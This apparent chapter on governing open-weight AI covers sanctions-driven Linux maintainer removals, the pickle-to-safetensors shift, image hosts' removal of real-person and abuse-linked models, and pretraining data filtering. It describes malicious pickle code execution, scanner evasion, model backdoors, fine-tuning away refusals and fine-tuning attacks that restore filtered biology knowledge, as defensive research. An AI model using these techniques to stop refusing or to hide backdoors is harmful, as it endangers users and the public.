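In October 2024 the project changed its membership without any of this debate. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, posted a patch that removed about a dozen people from the MAINTAINERS file. Most had Russian email addresses. He gave "various compliance requirements" as the only reason and wrote that they could return if they supplied sufficient documentation. Torvalds merged the patch and refused to reverse it when people protested.

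A few days later another senior developer, James Bottomley, apologised for how the project had handled the matter and explained the legal advice behind it. Much of the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States. Developers could not stay in the file if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions list or controlled by a company that was.

US officials had little power over a driver author in Moscow, but they did have power over Torvalds, who lives in Oregon, and over the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that employs him and Kroah-Hartman. The foundation and the two developers control the file and faced legal penalties themselves, so the change took effect at once. No contributor had to agree to it or report anything truthfully. Sanctions law could also be applied to a model host in the United States, although a developer could then move to a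 host in China.

The sanctions led the developers to lose their standing in the project, and the project lost people who knew their drivers. Serge Semin, who had worked on support for Russian Baikal processors, wrote a farewell message to the mailing list. But the removed maintainers' code stayed in the kernel, and anyone in Russia could still download, run and modify it. Russia's digital ministry spoke of building a separate Linux community with other countries.

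### Kernels outside the rules

Anyone may ship a modified kernel without asking Torvalds. The kernel's licence, the GPL, requires a company that distributes a modified kernel to offer its customers the source code. It does not require the company to send its changes to the mainline, collect signatures or disclose the use of AI. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), when some people objected to AI-written code in July 2026, Torvalds told them to "fork it" (start their own version) or walk away.

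But keeping a separate version is expensive. Power plants and railways may use the same computers for decades, while the mainline's long-term support has never lasted more than six years. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) describes how this gap led companies to maintain private kernels, each paying separately to find and apply fixes. Several of them now share the work through the Civil Infrastructure Platform, which supports selected kernels for at least ten years. Its five-person kernel team reviews more than 1,000 patches a month. For version 6.1 alone, it also handles about 2,000 entries a month from the public catalogue of security flaws. A program discards the entries that cannot apply, and the team reviews the rest by hand.

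Yoshitake Kobayashi, who presented the project's work, said its shared software can cut the effort of building and maintaining such a system by 70 percent. He was promoting his own project, but the companies' decision to pool the work also suggests that doing it alone takes much more effort. The platform accepts a fix only after Torvalds's maintainers have accepted it into the mainline, so its members depend on those maintainers even while running kernels that the mainline no longer supports. Desktop vendors also tend to stay close to the shared version. System76, a computer maker, builds its kernel from Ubuntu's, and LWN found fewer than 40 changes by System76 employees in the version it ships.

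Fine-tuners have less reason to stay close to the original model, because a downloaded model keeps working without regular fixes. They lose little by ignoring the rules the developer sets for later versions.

AI could also make private kernels cheaper to maintain. The blog LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes LWN's report from Prague, which mentions concern about companies using LLMs to maintain their own kernels and says there "does not seem to be much to be done about it". The blog also argues that without the tag nobody will be able to tell human code from AI code, which US copyright law does not protect, so nobody will be able to enforce the GPL. This seems exaggerated, since the kernel contains three decades of human code from before these tools existed. The worry about cost is more serious. If a company can have an AI adapt its private driver to each new kernel for a few dollars,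 it loses much less when a maintainer refuses the patch, and even the rule about signatures becomes easier to ignore.

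## How model files moved from pickle to safetensors

Before 2022, people mostly shared AI models as pickle files, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it. In September 2022 Hugging Face released a replacement called safetensors, which can hold only numbers and their labels. Nine in ten popular models published on its site in the year to June 2026 came without a pickle file. Hugging Face achieved this mostly by changing defaults. It still accepts pickle files, and hardly any owners of older models have deleted theirs.

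### How a model file can hide a program

A computer stores a model's weights in memory as tensors, which are grids of numbers. To share the model, its developer writes the tensors to a file, and the user's software rebuilds them. Pickle, a tool included with the programming language Python, can save almost anything this way because it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the original. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that a small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions in order. Most create something simple, such as a number or a list, but others fetch a function from the software on the user's computer and run it.

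A pickle file can make the Python interpreter call functions, and harmless models often need this to rebuild their more complicated parts. But the interpreter does not check what a function is for, so a malicious file can start a program the attacker chose as soon as someone loads the model. Researchers have found files on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an outsider control of the machine. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, saves them with pickle. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's model training by putting code into saved models.

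A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header is a text list of the tensors, including their names and number formats, and the rest of the file contains their values. The file contains no instructions for software to carry out. The header cannot exceed 100 megabytes, which, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, prevents a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) notes that a header with false tensor positions might still disrupt the software reading it, but that is far less serious than letting an attacker take over the computer.

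A safetensors file cannot store the model's design, so the user's software must already know how to arrange the numbers. This is easy for common designs and harder for unusual ones. Besides being safer, safetensors files load faster, because software can use the numbers directly from the disk without first copying them, and can read one tensor without loading the rest. According to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, by the research group EleutherAI, files load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. However, EleutherAI was promoting the format, and the gain surely varies with the model and the machine.

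### Changing the defaults

In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the image-model developer Stability AI paid the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors software. The firm found no flaw that would let a file run code, but it found vague wording in the specification and a missing check that allowed one file to pass as two different formats. The safetensors developers fixed both.

Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a library that many other programs use to load and save models. It changed the library in stages. At first, Transformers chose the safetensors version of a model if the user had installed the safetensors software. Then Hugging Face included that software with the library. It waited some months before making Transformers save new models as safetensors by default, so that people with older versions of the library could open them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning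 Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) dates this last change to 2023. From then on, a fine-tuner who ran the same training script as before got a safetensors file.

Version 5 of Transformers removed the option to save in the old format. According to *The Breaking Change*, by the blogger alm0stsurely (2026), this broke the export function of LlamaFactory, a fine-tuning tool that still tried to use the option. By then, other software also supported safetensors. *CryptoTensors* (2025) names vLLM, which many hosts use to run models, as an example, and says that many leading models now come as safetensors by default.

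PyTorch's developers instead tried to make pickle safer. In November 2022 they added a restricted way of loading that refuses any function outside a short approved list. It was optional for about two years. They began warning users in version 2.4 that it would become the default, which it did in version 2.6.

Restricted loading rejects some harmless models because they need functions that are not on its list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4 percent, restricted loading would have rejected at least one model. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in one month. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned the restriction off so that their models would keep loading. Their users, probably without knowing it, lost a protection that PyTorch had turned on by default.

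In April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark, the code and the governance, while two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. Existing files and software work as before. The transfer may matter more in the future. PyTorch's own save function still produces pickle files, but the two teams are working on letting PyTorch save models as safetensors.

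### Asking owners to convert old models

New defaults did not change models already online, so Hugging Face built a tool to convert them. Anyone could give it the address of a public PyTorch model, including somebody else's. The tool made a safetensors copy and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept (merge), reject or ignore.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 43,596 requests to convert model files to safetensors. Owners had merged only 13.9 percent of them, and 83.5 percent were still open. The share merged rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024. Owners merged 93 percent of the requests made by Hugging Face staff.

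Casey and colleagues conclude that outside developers either did not trust the tool or did not want to use it. Some had good reason to be cautious. In the few requests that led to a discussion, people reported converted files that crashed or performed worse, and one file gave the original model's output instead of the fine-tuned version's. But only 27 requests had comments from two or more people, so it is hard to know why the other owners did not reply. Many had probably moved on to other projects, or saw no reason to act on a request that a stranger had triggered. The staff's success rate may also have been high because they were often converting models they managed themselves.

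To study how older models changed, the same researchers took the nearly one million repositories on Hugging Face in August 2024 and selected the 1,032 that predated safetensors, contained a model file and had changed in 2024. Owners had added safetensors files to these repositories in 418 commits (recorded changes), and 95.7 percent of those commits merged a request from the conversion tool, so very few owners had converted a model themselves.

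Owners of about 400 of the 1,032 repositories accepted a conversion. The true share among older models must be lower, because the study excluded abandoned repositories and counted merging a conversion request in 2024 as a change that qualified a repository.

Of the repositories that accepted a conversion, 98.7 percent also kept the old pickle file. Keeping it helps people with old software, much as websites kept old TLS versions for visitors with old browsers. But programs can still load the pickle file, and the two copies will differ if the owner updates only one. Casey and colleagues advise owners to delete the old file.

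The conversion tool had its own security problem, because it had to open a pickle file to convert it. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this to hijack the service. Conversions in the study peaked a month later, at 131 on 27 March. Casey and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face had just released a repaired version.

### Scanning the files that remain

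Hugging Face scans every upload for malware and for suspicious functions in pickle files, and shows the result next to the file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared five hosts as of October 2025 and found comprehensive automatic scanning only at Hugging Face. ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub documented no automatic scanning, and OpenMMLab has people review each contribution. An attacker whose file Hugging Face blocks can therefore try a host with weaker checks.

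The scans also raise many false alarms. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3 percent) contained pickle files, 9,544 in total. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these files, and the most popular repository had 7.2 million monthly downloads. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and 685 had no valid result.

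The researchers treated those 685 files and the 21 "unsafe" ones as harmless in their tests. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of the 706, or 25 percent. Without the 21 files that Hugging Face had already flagged, the rate is still 23 percent.

PickleScan raises so many false alarms because it flags files mainly by the names of the functions they use, and harmless and malicious models can use the same ones. When a third of scanned files carry a "caution" label, users will probably learn to ignore it, as critics feared would happen with Chrome's SHA-1 warnings. Scanners also miss some malicious files. Kellas and colleagues built two that got past leading scanners. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, checks how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones, though they assembled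 the collection themselves.

Hugging Face could avoid these errors by refusing pickle uploads altogether, as browsers refused SHA-1 certificates. That would hurt developers whose models do not fit safetensors, and some of them might move to other hosts.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

Published figures for the change range from near failure to near completion, mainly because researchers counted different things.

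| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 | 44.9% contained pickle |
| Laufer and colleagues | Models "released with weights", from a set of 1.86 million, mid-2025 | 6.6% used safetensors |
| Siddiq and colleagues | File formats not counted; figure taken from Laufer and colleagues | 6.6% used safetensors |
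| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories under a year old with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, June 2026 | 9.3% contained pickle |

The 6.6 percent figure doesn't match the others and is probably wrong. Siddiq and colleagues present it as their own finding, but they measured how many models need custom code. Laufer and colleagues give the figure in an appendix and cite Hugging Face's page listing models by software library. Even if all of their 1.86 million models had come with weights, 6.6 percent would be only about 123,000. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting* reports more than 700,000 safetensors models on Hugging Face in the same year.

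One possible explanation is that each model's record names one main library, usually Transformers or something similar. Counting the models that name safetensors there would miss most of the models that use it as their file format.

Even an accurate figure for the share of all models that use safetensors would be a poor measure of users' safety, because hardly anyone uses most models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2.67 million public repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and large enough to hold a substantial model, only 7 percent had two or more likes.

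The Kellas and Qin studies both covered popular repositories, which makes their figures easier to compare, but they sampled repositories of different ages. Kellas and colleagues included old repositories, where owners usually keep the pickle file even after adding a safetensors copy. Qin and colleagues included only recent ones, whose creators mostly used software that no longer saves pickle by default. The fall from 44.9 to 9.3 percent in fifteen months therefore does not mean that owners removed most of their pickle files. New models have largely changed over to safetensors, while old repositories keep their pickle files for years, much as SHA-1 survived in places that visitors never saw.

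In March 2025, repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the total was still rising. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, which Transformers loads when both are available. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads, which is a better estimate than the total of how often people had no safer choice. These pickle-only repositories made up 21 percent of the repositories in the study and 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

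Some repositories without pickle store compressed models in GGUF instead of safetensors. GGUF also holds data without instructions, and it is popular for running chat models on home computers. Qin and colleagues' figure therefore shows how far pickle has declined but doesn't measure the spread of safetensors.

### Speed, safety and who benefits

Safetensors files are both safer and faster to load than pickle files, so it is hard to know which advantage persuaded people to switch. In one conversion request, a developer wrote that they wanted safetensors less as a precaution than because the files load much faster into an image-generation program. Casey and colleagues take this as a sign that outside developers worry less about security than Hugging Face does. But this is only one comment, and the researchers also found developers elsewhere discussing the dangers of pickle.

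PyTorch's restricted loading is better evidence, because it made loading safer but not faster. It remained optional for two years, and some library makers turned it off when it rejected their models. Safetensors might have met similar resistance if it had made loading slower. Speed probably mattered most to the few people who write inference software and model libraries, and they choose the defaults for everyone else. Most fine-tuners who now publish safetensors files never had to weigh speed against safety, because their software used the format by default.

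Publishing in safetensors does not seem to make a model much more popular. Wu and colleagues found that the format was only slightly more common among heavily downloaded models than among the rest, and the difference was negligible when they ranked models by likes.

Someone who opens only safetensors files is safe from code hidden in pickle files, even if everyone else continues to use pickle. There is therefore no weakest-link problem, and the benefit grows as more models become available in safetensors.

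Safetensors protects the people who download a model, so the person who uploads it gains less from switching. This is consistent with the many conversion requests that owners left unanswered. Hugging Face addressed this by writing the software, paying for the audit jointly with its partners, and making safetensors the easiest format to use. People training new models could then adopt it with almost no extra effort, and no penalty was necessary.

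### What a safe file can still contain

Some models come with separate Python files that tell the user's software how to run an unusual design. Siddiq and colleagues found such files in 36,697 of 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.7 percent. These files can contain malicious code even when the weights are in safetensors. Users normally have to give permission before the files run, but some wrongly believe they are only allowing the software to read a description of the model.

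Safetensors also doesn't change how a model behaves, because it preserves the weights exactly. Siddiq and colleagues describe backdoors, in which someone trains a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or image appears in its input. A backdoored model works just as well from a safetensors file as from a pickle file, and so does a model fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. A scanner that looks for hidden code will find nothing wrong with either model.

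## How image-model hosts restricted models of real people and abuse material

Switching to safetensors protects the user's own computer. Image models raise a harder problem because they mostly harm people who don't use them. Some people have used downloaded models to make sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. In 2023 researchers found links to child abuse images in the data used to train the most popular open-weight image models. In 2025 payment companies pushed Civitai, a leading host of image models, into removing every model of a real person. In both cases, files were deleted in one place but remained available in others.

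### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open-weight image model, was trained on LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION. The dataset consists of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions, but not the pictures themselves. LAION had filtered the links for illegal material before releasing them.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report dated 20 December 2023, found that the dataset linked to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that the filters had missed. The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators* gives 1,008 confirmed cases, and Fortune (2023) gives more than 3,200 suspected ones.

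LAION took the dataset offline immediately. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, it also asked users to stop using the old version and delete their copies, though it could do no more than ask. Eight months later LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, made with the Stanford researchers and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They compared the dataset with lists of known abuse material and removed 2,236 links, about one entry in 2.6 million. Many of those links were probably already dead, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Anyone with an old copy can delete the entries that are missing from the new version.

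This worked well for people who wanted clean data, because LAION and its partners did the difficult part once and everyone else could use the result for free.

### Why the old models stayed in use

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel singled out models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, and recommended that people stop distributing them "where feasible". PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it in the summer of 2024.

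A few months later, *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Runway had deleted its copy, so these must have come from copies other people had uploaded. Automated programs probably made some of the downloads, but the removal clearly did not end the model's use.

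Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion with Runway and others, had already released a safer replacement, version 2.0, trained on more strictly filtered data. But fine-tuners had built thousands of add-ons for version 1.5, and add-ons for one model usually don't work with another. Users who switched would have lost their favourite styles and characters to benefit strangers, and they faced no penalty for staying with version 1.5.

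Better base data also has little effect on what fine-tuners do next. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a study of Civitai, notes that fine-tuners train on their own small, mostly undisclosed collections. Even if every developer had retrained from scratch on Re-LAION-5B, a fine-tuner could have added harmful material afterwards.

### What companies promised about child abuse material

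In April 2024 ten companies signed Safety by Design, a set of principles for keeping AI from producing child sexual abuse material. Thorn, an American child-safety charity, drew up the principles with the non-profit All Tech Is Human, but acted only as a convener. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Hugging Face was not among them. The companies promised to keep abuse material out of training data, guard against it when releasing and hosting models, and report on their progress.

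Civitai later reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and was removing five to ten models a month. These figures are the company's own and do not include models it missed. Hawkins and colleagues came across no models on Civitai for realistic depictions of minors, which gives the company's account some outside support.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched more widely, checking eight hosts and archives for image models whose own descriptions advertised uses that the major hosts prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, counting each version and copy separately, and had used an AI classifier to label 1,105 of them as concerning minors in sexual contexts. The classifier made some mistakes, and many of these 1,105 models may produce cartoon characters rather than realistic children. Still, the hosts' rules had not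 kept such models off the sites, or even stopped people from advertising them.

Where Civitai enforced its ban on realistic models of children, it had a legal reason as well as the pledge. Possessing or distributing child abuse material is a serious crime in most countries, so a host that tolerates it risks prosecution. Before 2025, hosting models of adult celebrities carried much less legal risk.

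### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai opened in 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Most models that imitate real people are LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a base model to one person, character or style.

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag as of the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times, and almost 2,400 of the models had appeared in December. The researchers also hand-labelled a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face and found 2,083 models of identifiable people, 96 percent of which depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous. One person with the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

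Civitai's rules prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people, but the site applied this only to the pictures it displayed. A model of an actress could stay as long as its sample pictures showed her fully dressed, regardless of what users made with it on their own computers. About one in seven of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy". Users could also offer rewards for new models and images, and Ghosh and colleagues found that 323 of 4,847 such requests sought depictions of real people. Some asked for explicit content despite the rules.

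Almost half of the 2,804 people who uploaded "Celebrity" models had shared just one, while one person had shared 975. The uploaders earned very little, as Hawkins and colleagues estimate that all these models together had received about $1,500 in tips. Threatening the uploaders' income would therefore have achieved little, but Civitai itself depended on selling memberships and Buzz, the site's currency.

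### How Civitai lost its card payments

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Civitai bans several kinds of extreme content, stops creators earning from content that depicts real people, and makes that content harder to find |
| 19 May | The Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, takes effect with the president's signature |
| 20 May | Civitai announces that its card processor will leave on 23 May |
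| 22 May | The processor leaves a day early, and Civitai announces the removal of all models and images of real people |
| July | Tensor.Art, a rival host, restricts sexual content and celebrity models |
| 13 October | Civitai relaunches a separate site without sexual content, which accepts cards |

Civitai made the April changes under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor still considered the site outside its "comfort zone" despite the changes. It kept the new rules anyway because other processors would not talk to it without them.

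The ban on real people was therefore an attempt to win a new payment processor. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban a requirement for continuing talks with processors, and also cited the Take It Down Act and the European Union's AI Act. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and non-sexual images as well as sexual ones. It even applied to a drawing of Indiana Jones if the drawing looked like Harrison Ford.

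While Civitai had no card processor, it sold Buzz and memberships through cryptocurrency and American bank transfers, and warned creators that the fund that paid them would probably shrink. It expected card payments to return in June, but still had no processor in July. In October it solved the problem by splitting the business. The site without sexual content got its own currency and card payments, while the main site continued to allow adult material (Civitai, 2025). The company went without card payments for nearly five months, and did not say in its announcements how much revenue it lost.

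Payment companies had this power because a website that charges its users can hardly do without them. A processor handles the site's card transactions and must follow the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Few networks exist, so a site they consider too risky cannot switch to another, just as a certificate authority could not switch to another set of browsers. Many users had moved their models to Tensor.Art, but in July it restricted the same material and switched off its tool for importing models from Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also blamed payment companies. Tensor.Art called the restrictions temporary and, as 404 Media noted, did not seem ready to give up the content permanently.

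A developer also briefly controlled what a host could offer. At the end of July, Stability AI's new rules prohibited using its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its own image generator, though people could still run them on their own computers.

### Where the deleted models went

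Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before removing them. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face, often under names that did not indicate what they were. The reporter traced them using a list from two University of Zurich researchers, who had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models.

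Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and it is unclear whether the models broke its rules. 404 Media found nothing in the content policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues had earlier quoted a clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents. The clause may have changed in between, or 404 Media may have read it as not covering models. Either way, Hugging Face had mostly waited for complaints, and users rarely complain about a file they cannot recognise.

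Wang and colleagues describe a separate archive site that publishes no content policy. By May 2026 it listed 997 of the harmful models in their study that Civitai had removed, all still available. The number of harmful models on the archive jumped on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule changes, which Wang and colleagues call a migration. But the archive itself copies models from other hosts, so one large import could explain the jump. Creators hardly left Civitai, where the number of new harmful models of all kinds went from 451 in April to 446 in May.

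The archive relies heavily on Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 copies there to only 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could remove much of the archive by acting against a few hundred uploaders. The researchers suggest that hosts share the hashes of models they have banned, so that each can recognise the same file if someone uploads it again. Child-protection organisations already share hash lists for abuse images, and LAION used them to clean its dataset. A hash identifies only exact copies of a file, but this method suits an archive because it stores exact copies.

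Payment companies have less leverage over Hugging Face than they had over Civitai, because Hugging Face does not depend on selling adult images. That may be why the pressure that changed two other hosts within months had no visible effect on Hugging Face.

### Did availability fall, or only move?

The 5,000 models on Hugging Face were about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. The archivists were still working, and others surely kept private copies, so the share preserved may end up much higher. But visitors to Civitai could no longer find a model of a celebrity by searching for her name. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 4chan user who complained in July 2025 that models of two particular women had become impossible to find.

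People who knew where to look had less trouble finding models. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied another part of 4chan between late January and early March 2026. Users there had posted working links to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all through a single archive. Sixty-three percent of the models shared through that archive had been deleted by their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

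Nobody has measured downloads the same way before and after the ban. Wang and colleagues classified only 935 models as imitating real people in 2026, far below the Oxford figure of 34,439 from Hawkins and colleagues. But Wang's team searched for advertised harmful uses with a short list of keywords, while Hawkins's team counted everything with a certain tag, so we can infer little from the two figures about how far availability fell. Medeiros and colleagues saw discussion of models and tools rise in July and August 2025 and suspected that activity had moved from Civitai to 4chan. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they have no pre-ban level for comparison.

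The evidence about the images themselves is better. In early May 2025 MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing an essential service provider, a week after the Take It Down Act passed the House of Representatives. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other sites until the end of September. It used the number of other pornographic posts on each site to estimate how many deepfakes people would have posted if nothing had changed. The actual numbers were higher than estimated on all three sites. On one, the rise began before either event, so the closure cannot explain all of it. Civitai's ban came in the same period, and if it led people to make fewer such images, the effect was too small to stop the increase.

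The ban also covered a shrinking part of the problem. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8 percent of the sexual deepfakes they collected depicted non-celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research, though some of that research looked at sites that allowed only celebrities. Newer tools no longer need a model made for one particular person, so deleting such models does not protect a classmate or a colleague.

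Making models harder to find still does some good. Sexual deepfakes harm one victim at a time, and each casual user who gives up may spare somebody, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the least strict host. Medeiros and colleagues call action by platforms "necessary but insufficient", which seems right.

### The objection to payment companies setting the rules

Payment companies are unelected, and Civitai had no court or regulator to appeal to when its payment processor left. By Civitai's account, the processor objected to a whole category of business, including material that was legal and moderated. The resulting ban on models of real people removed those of actresses and also those of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire. The American Civil Liberties Union has complained to US regulators about Mastercard's rules for adult sites, arguing that they harm people who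 do legal sex work.

Payment companies also enforce their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe did business with Civitai even though Stripe's published policy excluded adult content. A company that ignores its own rule until the publicity becomes awkward is protecting its reputation, which helps the people in the images only when their interests match the company's.

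But those people had no say in Civitai's earlier rules either, and the law gave them little help. Medeiros and colleagues note that the Take It Down Act applies to people who publish intimate images and to the platforms that display them. Since May 2026, those platforms have had to let victims request removal. The act does not cover people who make or share the models. The European Union has agreed to ban AI tools that undress people in images, but has delayed the ban until at least December 2027.

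## Whether developers will filter and test models before releasing weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so the most durable safety work has to happen before release. Researchers and policymakers ask developers to take four burdensome steps: remove dangerous material from the training data, fine-tune the finished model to cause harm and measure what it can then do, release it in stages, and publish the results. Only a handful of companies can train a model near the frontier, so there are far fewer developers to persuade than fine-tuners. But these steps mostly protect outsiders, so by the adoption rule a developer has little reason of its own to take them.

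### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned how to answer them. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and a little more training can make it accessible again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it at all. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some with text related to biological weapons and some without.

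Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms such as "pathogen" and keeps those with fewer than two, about 92 percent of the total. This takes almost no computing. A small AI classifier then reads the rest and discards those that look dangerous, which took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document the program flagged, more than 8 percent of the total. That removes a lot of harmless biology text, but the researchers saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities.

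They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to those a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights), while the best safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Those safeguards also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Harmless fine-tuning is therefore much less likely to undo filtering than to undo safeguards added after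 training.

The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which anyone can rent. Casper and colleagues doubt that computing costs alone would stop an attacker. They ask whether finding suitable training text would be a more serious obstacle, but nobody knows yet.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a research abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. But a capable model may understand the paper much better than the person does.

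### Which dangers a filter can reach

Newer work, done at small scale, mostly supports filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viral proteins but not on others. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, which is encouraging for filtering much larger ones.

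*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and added steps between the ordinary training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. An attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at the text it was supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size. The paper used medicine as a convenient stand-in for knowledge developers might want to remove, and few customers would want a model with no medical knowledge.

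OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It reused an earlier model's filters for weapons-related text and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on the full datasets, after training both to stop refusing. It found that the halving made no substantial difference to gpt-oss's biology scores. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, because they removed every document their filter flagged, while gpt-oss was still trained on many biology papers. But it does mean that a developer can accurately say it filtered its data even if the filtering had hardly any effect.

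Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but does little for simple tendencies, such as writing abusive text. They list several unsolved problems: web text comes in hundreds of languages, a developer may discover a faulty filter only after an expensive training run, and a model might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. The American company Thinking Machines raises the last of these concerns in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It gives biology as an example of a field where filtering might work, because much of the knowledge there consists of specific experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere. It calls this an open research question.

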